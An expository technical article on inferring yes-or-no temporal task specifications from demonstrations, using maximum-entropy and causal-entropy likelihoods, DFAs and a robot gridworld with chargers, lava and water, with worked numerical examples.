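# Inferring Boolean temporal tasks from demonstrations with maximum-entropy models

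## Inferring a yes-or-no task from behaviour

Specification inference from demonstrations means working out, from recordings of an agent's behaviour, which yes-or-no rule the agent was trying to satisfy. A run as a whole either satisfies or violates such a rule, for example "reach a charger and never touch lava". The problem lies between two older fields: grammatical inference, which reconstructs formal rules from strings labelled good or bad, and inverse reinforcement learning, which reconstructs numerical goals from observed behaviour. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2018) treated finding the rule as a probability problem and used the principle of maximum entropy to calculate how likely a recording is under each candidate rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte extended the approach with several co-authors and gathered the work in his Berkeley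 dissertation.

Much of that work uses one small example. A robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid of tiles and senses the colour of the tile beneath it. Yellow tiles are chargers, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water, brown tiles dry the robot off, and white tiles do nothing. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues set three rules for the robot. It must reach a yellow tile, it must never touch a red one, and if it steps on a blue tile, it must step on a brown one before it goes to yellow.

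The first two rules lend themselves to a score on individual tiles, positive for yellow and negative for red, but the water rule does not. If a robot on a white tile is about to step onto a neighbouring charger, the step is fine if it came by a dry route, but breaks the rule if it went through water and skipped the drying tile. A score that depends only on the current tile and move cannot distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires the robot's history, and the 2018 paper counts two bits of it: whether the robot is wet, and whether it has ever charged while wet.

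A programmer who knew the rule could add those two bits to the description of the robot's situation, but someone trying to infer the rule does not know which bits to add. Recording the robot's entire history is impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four moves available, ten steps allow 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different sequences of moves. This problem is known as the curse of history.

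### Traces, specifications and candidates

The environment is modelled as a Markov decision process without the usual reward for each state, because the agent's goal is what has to be inferred. The model has a finite set of states S, a starting state, a finite set of actions A, and a table of probabilities Pr(s′ | s, a) for landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the grid with eight rows and eight columns, where a wind pushes the robot down with probability 1/32 whatever it tries to do.

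A trace is one complete run, a sequence of T state-action pairs. A specification, φ, is a set of traces: φ ⊆ (S × A)^T. For example, "avoid lava" is the set of all traces that contain no red tile. Treating rules as sets makes them easy to combine or negate, since "both rules" is an intersection, "either rule" a union and "not this rule" a complement. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that the same abstract task, "avoid lava", corresponds to a different concrete set of traces whenever the world changes.

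There are far too many sets of traces to consider them all. An eight-by-eight grid with four moves has 256 state-action pairs, so ten steps give 2⁸⁰ possible sequences (most of them physically impossible), and every subset of these is formally a specification. Nearly all of these subsets are arbitrary lists that nobody would call a task. The analyst therefore fixes a candidate class, Φ, which is the set of specifications the inference chooses from. In the 2018 experiment, Φ held 930 candidates built from short formulas, some of them odd, such as a rule that the robot should be wet before it enters lava. The 2021 paper allowed every rule that a finite-state machine over tile colours can check, which is an infinite class. The choice of Φ matters because the method returns the best-scoring candidate even when the true rule is missing from Φ.

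### The water rule as a formula and as a machine

Temporal logic extends "and", "or" and "not" with operators about time. The gridworld needs three, all of which look backwards. Number the steps of a trace from 0. At step i:

- H a, read "historically a", holds if a held at every step from 0 to i.
- P a, read "once a", holds if a held at one or more steps from 0 to i.
- a S b, read "a since b", holds if b held at some step j no later than i, and a held at every step after j up to and including i.

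*Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser game that teaches temporal logic, gives these definitions for finite traces. All three include the present step. This matters because a formula about the past is evaluated at the last step of the trace, the convention in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024). If H left out the present, a robot could walk into lava on its final move and still pass.

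The first two rules are now P yellow and H ¬red, where ¬ means "not". The water rule, as Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues write it, is

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)).

The water rule requires that whenever the robot is on yellow and has previously touched blue, it has touched brown since it last touched blue. The sequence white, blue, brown, yellow satisfies the rule, but white, brown, blue, yellow does not, because the robot got wet after drying off. A robot that charges first and gets wet afterwards satisfies the rule. So does one that never charges, which is why the rule has to be combined with P yellow.

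The same rule can be written as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), a machine that reads a sequence of symbols one at a time. A DFA has a finite set of states, an alphabet of symbols (here the tile colours), a transition function that fixes the next state from the current state and symbol, a starting state, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. Three states are enough for the water rule.

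| Current state | On blue | On brown | On yellow | On red or white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start, accepting) | Wet | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| Wet (accepting) | Wet | Dry | Failed | Wet |
| Failed (rejecting) | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Tracking whether the robot is wet and whether it has ever charged while wet takes three states rather than four, because once it has charged while wet, it no longer matters whether it is wet now. A second three-state machine covers charging and lava. Running the two machines side by side and merging states that can never lead to different verdicts leaves five states for the whole task.

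Every formula built from past-time operators converts into an equivalent DFA, according to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*. The converse is false. For example, no such formula can express "touch blue an even number of times", which a two-state DFA can check. A DFA also makes memory explicit, and *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) interprets the number of states in the smallest DFA for a rule as the least memory needed to recognise it.

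### What the learner knows and what it must find

The inference problem takes four inputs: the environment M, a collection X of recorded traces, the candidate class Φ, and a prior probability for each candidate, set before anyone looks at the recordings. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia define the answer as

φ* = the member of Φ that maximises Pr(X | M, φ) · Pr(φ).

Bayes' rule ranks candidate tasks by their probability given the recordings, which is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The likelihood is the probability that a demonstrator with task φ would have produced these recordings. The prior can favour simple rules.

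The learner is given the dynamics (including the wind), the colours of the tiles and the length T of a run. It is not given the specification, the probability p that the demonstrator satisfies it, or how the demonstrator chooses its moves. The likelihood therefore can't be computed without a model of how an agent trying to satisfy a specification φ behaves. The maximum-entropy principle provides that model. In its simplest form, the resulting likelihood depends on the candidate specification only through the demonstrator's success rate p, the success rate of random action, and which recordings satisfy the specification.

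Grammatical inference has long-established methods for finding a small DFA that agrees with a list of traces, each labelled good or bad. The learner cannot apply these methods directly to demonstrations, because demonstrations have no labels. It can instead use the fact that an agent chose these moves in a known world where other moves were available.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia open with a robot on a windy grid that tries to reach yellow while avoiding red, but fails because the wind pushes it off course. Although the recording never shows the task done properly, anyone who sees the moves the robot attempted can make a fair guess at the intended task. If the same trace were given as an example labelled "bad", it would only rule out the candidate tasks that count it as a success.

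The water rule can be inferred in a similar way. In the 2021 paper's example, the robot tries to move left, slips into a water tile, goes to a drying tile and then heads downwards. The recording stops before it reaches a charger. A direct path from the water to a charger was available, so the detour suggests that the task requires drying off before charging, not just charging and avoiding lava. In a later experiment based on this example, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L\*LM*, gave a language model a written description of the task that left out the drying rule, and combined its answers with the demonstrations. Neither source alone was enough to recover the correct DFA consistently.

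This extra information can mislead a learner whose model of the world is wrong, whereas a correct label stays correct whatever the learner believes. A detour, for example, is informative only if the shorter route was open. If a wall blocked that route and the learner's map omits the wall, the learner will explain the detour by adding a false requirement to the task it infers.

A classic result also shows that positive examples alone cannot identify an arbitrary regular language, the kind of rule a DFA checks. Vazquez-Chanlatte therefore aims to infer a probability distribution over rules rather than identify the rule exactly. With luck, the distribution concentrates on the right rule.

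### Entropy and inverse reinforcement learning

Entropy measures how unpredictable a random outcome is. An outcome with probability x has a surprise of ln(1/x), measured in nats, and the entropy of a distribution is its average surprise. A robot that chooses evenly among four moves has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats per move, while one that always goes north has an entropy of zero.

Under the principle of maximum entropy, a modeller chooses the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the known facts. Suppose the only known fact is that a demonstrator succeeds in 80% of its runs. It may always take the same successful route, but a modeller who assumed so would have no evidence for it. In a grid without chance, the maximum-entropy distribution spreads the 80% evenly over all the traces that satisfy the rule and the remaining 20% evenly over all those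 that do not. Where chance plays a part, the calculation has to condition each action only on what the agent has seen so far. The argument for the principle is caution, and it does not require that demonstrators act at random. Vazquez-Chanlatte cites a theorem that the causal form of the principle minimises the worst-case prediction loss over all behaviour consistent with the same facts. The theorem does not show whether a given person or robot behaves in anything like this way.

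Researchers first applied the maximum-entropy method to demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the behaviour, but this problem has too many solutions. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, and in a world without chance, a reward given only for the exact traces in the recordings makes only those traces optimal. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assigns each reward a definite distribution over behaviour, so researchers can compare rewards by how probable they make the recordings. Specification inference uses the same method but restricts the reward to one if the complete trace satisfies φ and zero if it does not.

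### Why a yes-or-no task and not a learned reward

That restriction gives up a lot of expressive power, but Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues had reasons beyond memory for accepting it. One is that rules are easy to combine. In their experiment, the robot already has the task "charge and avoid lava" and learns the water rule from five demonstrations. Combining the two means intersecting the sets of runs that satisfy them, so any run that satisfies the combined task satisfies both. The natural way to combine numerical rewards is a weighted sum, but the robot's behaviour then depends on the relative scale of the rewards.

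Their other reason is a failure they constructed. They removed the water and drying tiles and used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward to the task of charging while avoiding lava. They then had an agent maximise the discounted sum of that reward with a discount factor of 0.69, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by 0.69^k. In the original grid, the agent avoided the lava and reached a charger. When they deleted one charger in the top left but kept the same reward and discount factor, the highest-scoring path ran through the lava to another charger, although a safe path existed.

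In a made-up example, reaching a charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the run, stepping on a lava tile gives a penalty of 3, and both are discounted by a factor of 0.69 per step. A safe charger three steps away is worth 10 × 0.69³, about 3.29, far more than any other route. If that charger is removed, the next one is eight steps away by the safe route, worth 0.51, or four steps away with lava on the second step, worth 2.27 − 1.43 = 0.84, so the agent crosses the lava. With a lava penalty of 5, it would take the safe route instead. But in the original grid an optimal agent behaves identically under either penalty, so its behaviour there doesn't show which route it will take once the charger is removed.

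A discount factor of 0.69 is equivalent to assuming that the episode ends with probability 0.31 at each step. (The dissertation's introduction mistakenly gives the ending probability as 0.69; a note in its fourth chapter has 1 − 0.69.) The 2018 paper acknowledges that a different discount factor would avoid the accident, but objects that someone would have to notice the problem and choose the new factor, which defeats the purpose of learning the task automatically. The example, one hand-made grid with one discount factor, shows that learned rewards can fail this way, but the paper does not estimate how often they do. A yes-or-no task rules out this version of the failure, because a trace that touches red fails however quickly it reaches a charger. This protection extends only as far as the inferred rule is correct, which needs to be tested in changed environments.

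The authors also concede that some objectives, such as "run as fast as possible", are not yes-or-no rules because they have no natural pass mark. They argue that such goals can often emerge from a Boolean task in a suitable environment. If a runner risks falling into a losing state at every time step, the task "win the race" already gives it a reason to hurry. This works, but it moves the preference for speed out of the task and into the model of the world, so whoever writes that model has to get the risk per step roughly right.

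## Scoring a candidate task against random behaviour

A candidate rule explains a recording well if an agent pursuing that rule would be much more likely to produce the recording than an agent acting at random. Random action is the baseline because it is the maximum-entropy prediction when the modeller knows nothing about the agent's goal. In 2018, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduced this comparison to a short formula, which defines the non-causal model. This model is exact only if the environment is deterministic or the demonstrator fixes its whole plan in advance.

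### From a success rate to a probability for every trace

Take an agent that chooses each of its T actions uniformly at random. Its probability of producing a given trace ξ is

r(ξ) = (1/|A|)^T × the product of Pr(s′ | s, a) over the steps of the trace.

The random rate q is the sum of r(ξ) over all traces that satisfy φ. A computer can estimate q by simulation or calculate it exactly.

Now suppose that the demonstrator satisfies φ with probability p. Countless distributions over traces have this property. The modeller chooses the distribution P that stays closest to random action, which means the one with the smallest relative entropy,

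Σ P(ξ) ln(P(ξ) / r(ξ)),

subject to two constraints: all the probabilities add up to 1, and those of the satisfying traces add up to p. In a grid without wind, every possible trace has the same r(ξ), so minimising relative entropy is the same as maximising ordinary entropy. In a windy grid the two differ. Ordinary entropy would treat a gust that comes once in 32 steps as if it were as likely as calm, whereas relative entropy starts from the real odds.

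The solution comes from Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising under constraints. The derivative of P ln(P/r) with respect to P is ln(P/r) + 1. At the minimum, ln(P/r) therefore has one constant value for all violating traces, and a value larger by some amount θ for all satisfying traces. In other words,

P(ξ) = r(ξ) · e^θ / Z if ξ satisfies φ, and r(ξ) / Z if it does not.

Here θ is the rationality (the 2018 paper writes λ) and Z is the normalising constant.

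Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues refer readers to Levine's (2018) tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, for this exponential form. Levine derives a more general version differently. He attaches to every step a yes-or-no variable meaning "this step was optimal" and gives it the probability exp(reward). Given that every step was optimal, the probability of a trace is proportional to its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. That exponential can take a different value for every trace with ordinary numerical rewards, but it takes only two values, e^θ and 1, with a specification, and the two constants have an exact solution.

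Random action puts total probability q on the satisfying traces and 1 − q on the rest, so the constraints become

q · e^θ / Z = p and (1 − q) / Z = 1 − p.

The equation on the right gives Z = (1 − q)/(1 − p). Putting that into the one on the left gives e^θ/Z = p/q. The result is the closed form of the 2018 paper:

P(ξ) = r(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ, and r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

In a hypothetical windless grid, random action makes every sequence of moves equally likely. If 5% of the sequences satisfy the rule and the demonstrator succeeds in 80% of its runs, each satisfying sequence is 0.8/0.05 = 16 times as probable as under random action, and each violating sequence is 0.2/0.95 ≈ 0.21 times as probable. Any given satisfying sequence is therefore 76 times as probable as any given violating one, so θ = ln 76 ≈ 4.33.

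The same result follows without calculus. Relative entropy splits into three parts: how far the success rate p departs from q, how far the demonstrator's choice among successful traces departs from random, and how far its choice among failures does. Fixing p fixes the first part. The other two reach their minimum of zero when the demonstrator picks among successes, and among failures, in the same proportions as random action would. The model therefore describes an agent that cares only about succeeding. In a windless grid, this agent is as likely to go straight to the charger by a given route as to follow one that arrives on the last step, unlike real demonstrators who like short routes.

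### Adding up the demonstrations

Suppose there are n demonstrations and k of them satisfy φ. If the runs are independent, their probabilities multiply. The factors r(ξ) are the same for every candidate, so they cancel when the analyst compares candidates. Dividing by the probability of the same runs under random action and taking logarithms gives the score:

score(φ) = k ln(p/q) + (n − k) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

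A term whose logarithm is multiplied by zero counts as zero. A rule that every trace satisfies has p = q = 1 and a score of 0. A score of 0.69 nats (ln 2) means the demonstrations are twice as probable under the rule as under random action.

The score depends on the specification only through q, p and k. The 2018 paper presents this as the model's main contribution, because it largely avoids the curse of history. But it also means that much of what a person would notice in a recording doesn't affect the score. In the grid with water, for example, the robot might get wet, dry off and charge in one run, and stay dry throughout in another. Both runs satisfy the water rule and raise its score by the same amount. The detour matters only for other candidates, such as "never touch blue", which the first run violates and the second satisfies. Similarly, a robot that touches lava on its final step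 lowers the score of "avoid lava" as much as one that walks straight in.

In a deterministic environment, q is the share of action sequences that satisfy the rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte points out that the formula then matches the size principle from the study of concept learning, which says that an example supports a concept more strongly when the concept has fewer members.

The score assumes that runs are independent, so repeated runs can inflate it. If an analyst copies one recording ten times, the score grows tenfold although the evidence hasn't changed. A demonstrator who repeats one route out of habit has a similar but smaller effect.

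### The score as a distance between two coins

An analyst rarely knows p in advance. An obvious choice is the observed fraction, p = k/n. Putting it into the score gives

score(φ) = n · D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability q. Over many tosses of the p-coin, it is the average logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under the p-coin to its probability under the q-coin. It is zero when the coins have the same bias and positive otherwise. For a coin of bias 0.9, the divergence is 0.37 nats per toss from a fair coin and 3.82 from a coin of bias 0.01. The divergence is also the part of the relative entropy that remains at the minimum, so the score per demonstration is the smallest departure from random action that a success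 rate of p requires.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues write the divergence form as an approximation because the fraction of successes in a small sample only roughly equals the demonstrator's true success rate. If the analyst defines p as the observed fraction, the equation is exact. That choice also gives each rule its highest possible score on these demonstrations. Setting p equal to q would give a score of zero, so no fitted score is negative.

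Vazquez-Chanlatte also interprets the score using Sanov's theorem, which describes how improbable it is for a sample to differ from its source. The score then measures how untypical the demonstrations would be if the agent had acted at random. When p is at least q, the probability that n random runs would satisfy the rule at least k times is at most e^(−score). If q is 0.05 and all ten runs satisfy the rule, the score is 30.0 nats and the probability is 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion.

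This bound also limits the chance that some rule in a large candidate class will fit the data by luck. With 930 candidates, as in the 2018 experiment, the chance that random runs would give any of them a score of 10 nats or more is at most 930 · e^(−10), or about 4%. A score well above 10 is therefore good evidence against random action, but much weaker evidence for the particular rule. If the demonstrator wants to reach a charger, then "reach a charger or a drying tile" will also do far better than chance, even though that wasn't the goal. Only the difference between two candidates' scores is evidence about which of them is right.

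### Why a rule ties with its negation

Fitting p to the data has the awkward consequence that φ and its negation ¬φ get the same score. Negating φ changes the random rate from q to 1 − q, the observed fraction from p to 1 − p, and the number of satisfying runs from k to n − k. This swaps the two terms of the score and leaves their sum unchanged.

If all ten demonstrations reach a charger and random action does so 5% of the time, then "reach a charger" scores 30.0 nats. "Never reach a charger" also scores 30.0 nats, because none of the demonstrations satisfy it (p = 0) and random action satisfies it 95% of the time (q = 0.95). The high score correctly shows that the agent is not acting at random, but nobody would describe "never reach a charger" as its task, because the agent is avoiding that outcome.

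To break the tie, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as random action. They give probability zero to every candidate with p < q and treat the others as equally probable beforehand. Since ¬φ has success rate 1 − p and random rate 1 − q, exactly one of the pair survives unless p = q, in which case both score zero. The condition has a simple meaning in terms of rationality. Vazquez-Chanlatte's dissertation gives the formula

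θ = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)),

which is negative exactly when p < q. Requiring p ≥ q therefore excludes agents that put a negative weight on success.

The cut-off is abrupt and can remove a true rule that is easy to satisfy. Suppose that random action satisfies a rule 95% of the time and the demonstrator does so 97% of the time. The demonstrator then has a 26% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Even one failure lowers the observed success rate to 0.9, which is below the random rate, so the rule is removed. The loss in score is slight, since nine successes in ten would have given the rule only 0.2 nats without the cut-off. Removal matters more if the analyst had strong prior reasons to believe the rule, because the rule's probability becomes zero whatever its prior.

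### How a rule with a failure can win

Because the score weighs successes against their random rate, the best candidate need not be one that every demonstration satisfies. Consider a constructed example with ten demonstrations. Rule A says "reach a charger and never touch lava". All ten runs satisfy it, and its random rate is 0.05. Rule B adds that a wet robot must dry off before charging. Nine of the ten runs satisfy it, and its random rate is 0.01. With p fitted separately for each rule, the scores are:

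- A: 10 ln(1/0.05) = 30.0 nats.
- B: 9 ln(0.9/0.01) + ln(0.1/0.99) = 40.5 − 2.3 = 38.2 nats.

B scores 8.2 nats higher than A, which makes the demonstrations about 3,800 times as probable under B. Under the model, nine successes in ten runs at a demanding task are better explained by a demonstrator who attempted that task and failed once than by one who performed an easier task perfectly and happened to dry off every time it mattered.

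If the tenth run had also satisfied B, B would score 46.1, which is 16.1 nats more than A, because B's random rate is five times smaller and each of the ten successes adds ln 5 to the difference. The actual failure lowers B's score by 7.8 nats, about half of that lead. With two failures, B would score 31.9, still ahead of A, and with three it would score 26.2, behind A. A rule that all ten runs satisfy would need a random rate below about 0.022 to beat B with its one failure.

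A learner that treated the demonstrations as positive examples could not reach this verdict, because it would discard B at the first violation. The verdict is right here because B's low random rate reflects a real requirement, but a rule can also have a low random rate merely because it describes the recordings in needless detail.

In an experiment by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, the true task scored highest even though one demonstration failed it. The demonstrator gave six unlabelled ten-step runs of the full task of charging, avoiding lava and drying off. In one run the robot kept slipping to the left and could not dry off in time. With p fitted to each rule's observed fraction, the full task scored 27 nats, the same task without the lava requirement scored 15, and "eventually recharge" scored 5. Random action scores 0 by definition. These figures come from the causal model, so the formula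 above does not reproduce them. The experiment covered only eight hand-picked candidates on one grid.

### Fitting the success rate or fixing it

B scored higher than A when each rule had its own p, 1 for A and 0.9 for B. An analyst might object that the single demonstrator had one level of skill, so the comparison should use the same p for both rules. Using the same p changes little in the constructed example.

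| Success rate for both rules | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24.8 | 35.9 |
| 0.9 | 28.9 | 38.2 |
| 0.99 | 29.9 | 36.8 |
| 0.999 | 29.9 | 34.5 |
| 0.99999 | 30.0 | 29.9 |

A overtakes B only when 1 − p falls below about 0.00001, so the analyst would have to believe that the demonstrator fails less than once in nearly 100,000 runs. When p is exactly 1, one violation gives B a score of minus infinity, and the method again treats every demonstration as a positive example.

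The table also shows that the choice of p matters most when a candidate has failures. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99999 adds only about one nat to the score of A, which has no failures, but lowers the score of B, which has one, by more than eight. A rough value of p is therefore enough if every serious candidate holds in every run. Otherwise, the analyst needs to choose p more carefully, because the demonstrator's assumed reliability determines how much each failure counts against a candidate.

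In their 2021 paper, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues recommend fixing p when there are only a few demonstrations and estimating it from the data when there are many. With one demonstration, the estimate of p can only be 0 or 1. If the run satisfies a rule, the estimate is 1 and the score is ln(1/q), so among the rules the run satisfies, the one that random action satisfies least often scores highest. If the run violates a rule, the estimate is 0, which is below the random rate of any rule that can be satisfied by chance, so the rule is rejected. If the only demonstration is a failure, this always eliminates the task that the demonstrator was attempting. Five demonstrations, as in the 2018 experiment, still give only a crude estimate. A demonstrator whose true success rate is 0.55 will succeed all five times in about one in 20 sets of five.

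Fixing p also causes problems, because no single value suits every candidate. Suppose the analyst sets p = 0.9 and considers a rule that random action satisfies 95% of the time. The model then describes a demonstrator who tries to satisfy the rule but does worse than chance. Each success multiplies the likelihood by 0.9/0.95, or about 0.95, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1/0.05, or 2, so violations count as evidence for the rule. In the constructed example, the negation of A has a random rate of 0.95 and all ten runs violate it, yet it would score 6.9 nats at p = 0.9. The condition p ≥ q removes such candidates, but with p fixed at 0.9 it removes every rule with a random rate above 0.9, including harmless ones that the demonstrator always satisfies. In a windy grid, a fixed p can also be too high if no policy succeeds that often.

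One way to avoid the difficulty with easy rules is to fix the rationality θ and derive the success rate p from it. In the non-causal model, θ = 10 implies a success rate of 0.9955 for a rule with a random rate of 0.01, 0.9991 for a random rate of 0.05, and 0.999998 for a random rate of 0.95. The success rate is always above the random rate and rises as the rule gets easier, as one would expect of a demonstrator with a constant level of effort. The scores in the constructed example would be 29.9 for A and 36.0 for B. The 2021 paper used the causal model with θ fixed at 10 in its experiments with one or two demonstrations. The results were nearly identical when p was instead brought as close to 4/5 as possible. That is reassuring, though both experiments concerned the same task in the same grid.

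A Bayesian could also average the likelihood over all values of p instead of choosing one. With equal weight on every value from 0 to 1, A would score 27.6 nats and B 36.8. Both scores are slightly lower than the fitted ones because the average includes values of p that fit the data poorly, but B's score is still well above A's.

None of these choices helps much when the only demonstration is a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested the non-causal model on the robot that the wind pushes off course on its way to a charger, with runs of 15 steps and p fixed at 0.9. "Avoid lava" scored −2.83, "eventually recharge" scored −3.16, and the two together, which was the robot's actual task, scored −3.17. All three tasks scored below random action, with the actual task lowest.

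A rule that the run violates scores ln(0.1/(1 − q)), so rules that are harder to satisfy by chance score lower, and the combined task, the hardest of the three, scores lowest. (The published figures must be in bits, although the paper defines its scores with natural logarithms, because at p = 0.9 one failure cannot lower a score by more than 2.30 nats. Read as bits, the figures correspond to random rates of about 0.29, 0.11 and 0.10.) The robot's attempted moves pointed to the charger, but the non-causal score counts them only through whether the whole run succeeded, and it failed.

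## Scoring when the environment is partly random

The non-causal score ranks the windblown robot's real task last because it does not separate the robot's choices from the effects of the wind. It gives each complete run a single weight, so raising the probability of success makes lucky outcomes more likely as well as good decisions. A model for a windy grid has to treat the two differently because a demonstrator controls its moves but not the wind.

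### An agent that foresees its luck

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action S, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and a risky action R, which succeeds with probability 0.1. Choosing at random succeeds half the time, so q = 0.5. If the demonstrator succeeds in 80% of its runs, the non-causal formula multiplies each successful run's probability under random choice by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each failed run's by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

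| Run | Random action | Non-causal model | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, success | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.7875 |
| S, failure | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.0875 |
| R, success | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0125 |
| R, failure | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.1125 |

Under the non-causal model, the agent chooses R in 26% of runs, and R then succeeds 0.08/0.26 of the time, or about 31%. But R's true success rate is only 10%. A real agent that chose R in 26% of its runs would succeed in 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1, or about 69%, of them. The model gets 80% by raising both actions' chances of success above their true values.

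Another way to see the error is to let a ten-sided die decide the outcome after the agent has chosen. S wins on 1 to 9 and R wins on 10, so exactly one action wins on every roll. The non-causal formula makes each winning combination of action and roll four times as probable as each losing one. The agent therefore chooses R in 20% of the runs where the die will show 1 to 9, and in 80% of the runs where it will show 10. Its choice depends on a die that nobody has rolled yet. (This agent has to fix its whole plan in advance, since it makes only one choice. Fixing the plan is therefore not enough to make the non-causal formula exact. The outcome has to follow from the plan as well.)

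Assuming a better demonstrator doesn't remove the problem. Even if p is 1, the non-causal model predicts that the agent chooses R in one run out of ten and succeeds in every run. A real agent that chose R that often would succeed in 82% of its runs.

The causal model keeps each action's chance of success fixed and changes only how often the agent chooses each action. To succeed in 80% of its runs, the agent has to choose S in 87.5% of them and R in 12.5%. For some runs, the two models shift the probability in opposite directions. Compared with random action, "chose S and failed" is 0.4 times as probable in the non-causal model and 1.75 times as probable in the causal model. For "chose R and succeeded", the factors are 1.6 and 0.25. The causal factor depends only on the action because the agent makes one choice and everything after it is chance.

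The same fault affects inverse reinforcement learning, where it can make bad gambles look attractive. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example simplified from the thesis of Brian Ziebart, who developed the causal method. An agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a sure route of two steps, or try a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. The shortcut is a bad bet, but if the agent discounts later rewards steeply enough, the non-causal model predicts that it will favour the shortcut. This happens because the run that ends in the bad state has a weight proportional to e^(−100), so it contributes almost nothing to the model, while the successful run's weight is only halved.

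### Entropy without hindsight

The repair starts with a different measure of how unpredictable an agent is. Write A₁, …, A_T for the actions of a run and S₁, …, S_T for the states in which the agent takes them. The causal entropy of the actions is

H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the steps t. Each term is the average uncertainty about the next action for an observer who has seen everything up to that moment. Ordinary conditional entropy has S₁, …, S_T in every term, so the observer also knows where the agent will end up. Vazquez-Chanlatte compares the two with describing a race live and describing it afterwards. Hindsight can only reduce uncertainty, so causal entropy is never smaller than the ordinary kind. If the agent chooses S 87.5% of the time, the causal entropy of its choice is 0.38 nats. For an observer who already knows whether the run succeeded,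 the uncertainty falls to 0.20 nats, because nearly all the successes come from S.

Gleave and Toyer show that a third quantity, the entropy of the whole trace, equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of the state transitions. A move with two equally likely outcomes adds 0.69 nats to the total, even though the agent does not control the outcome. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* calls this addition "bonus entropy" and notes that maximising it sends the agent towards the most random parts of its world. The 2018 specification model avoids the bonus by measuring relative entropy from random action, but it still allows the agent to foresee random outcomes.

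Adding one constraint to that model removes the foresight. The minimisation now considers only the distributions that some policy can produce in the real environment, where a policy, π, gives the probability of each action after each history. The probability of a trace is then the product of the action probabilities and the environment's own transition probabilities. The transition probabilities appear in both P(ξ) and r(ξ), so they cancel from the ratio, and the relative entropy becomes

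T ln|A| − H(A‖S).

Minimising the departure from random action is therefore the same as maximising causal entropy. In the example with S and R, the smallest departure that gives an 80% success rate is 0.32 nats with the real odds and 0.19 nats in the non-causal model. The non-causal figure is lower because the model reaches part of the 80% by changing the odds, which no real agent can do. The model incurs a penalty for this change, which Gleave and Toyer call a "log cost".

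The causal version is also easier to solve. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) notes that finding a policy of maximum causal entropy in a Markov decision process can be written as a convex problem, in which every local optimum is a global one. Maximising the entropy of the whole trace is non-convex even in a Markov decision process.

### Computing the policy backwards

A Lagrange multiplier again handles the constraint on the success rate. The agent maximises its causal entropy plus θ times its probability of success, so θ sets how much success counts against randomness. The solution comes from working backwards from the end of the run. Let h stand for a history, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far, and s for the current state. The calculation uses two numbers, V for a history and Q for a history followed by an action:

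- At the end of the run, V = θ if the trace satisfies φ and V = 0 if it does not.
- At a chance step, Q(h, a) is the average of V over the possible next states, each weighted by its probability Pr(s′ | s, a).
- At the agent's choice, V(h) = ln Σ exp Q(h, a), with the sum over the available actions.
- The policy is ln π(a | h) = Q(h, a) − V(h).

The log-sum-exp (the logarithm of a sum of exponentials) comes from the agent's last choice. Entropy plus average Q is largest when each action's probability is proportional to exp Q, and the maximum is ln Σ exp Q. The agent can expect this maximum from the choice, so it is the value of the history one step earlier, and the same argument applies at each step back to the start. V is therefore the largest attainable sum of future causal entropy and θ times the probability of success.

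For S and R, the recursion gives Q(S) = 0.9θ and Q(R) = 0.1θ, so the agent chooses S over R with odds of e^(0.8θ) to 1. Choosing S 87.5% of the time means odds of 7 to 1, so θ = ln 7/0.8 ≈ 2.43. The starting value V₀ is then 2.32, the sum of 0.38 nats of entropy and 2.43 × 0.8 from success.

The recursion also predicts how an agent responds to chance outcomes it has observed. Suppose the agent gets two attempts and needs only one success, with θ still at 2.43. If the first attempt succeeds, the second cannot change the result, so the agent chooses at random. If the first attempt fails, the agent faces the original problem and chooses S 87.5% of the time. On the first attempt, it chooses S only 66% of the time, because it can still succeed on the second. Overall, it succeeds in 92% of runs.

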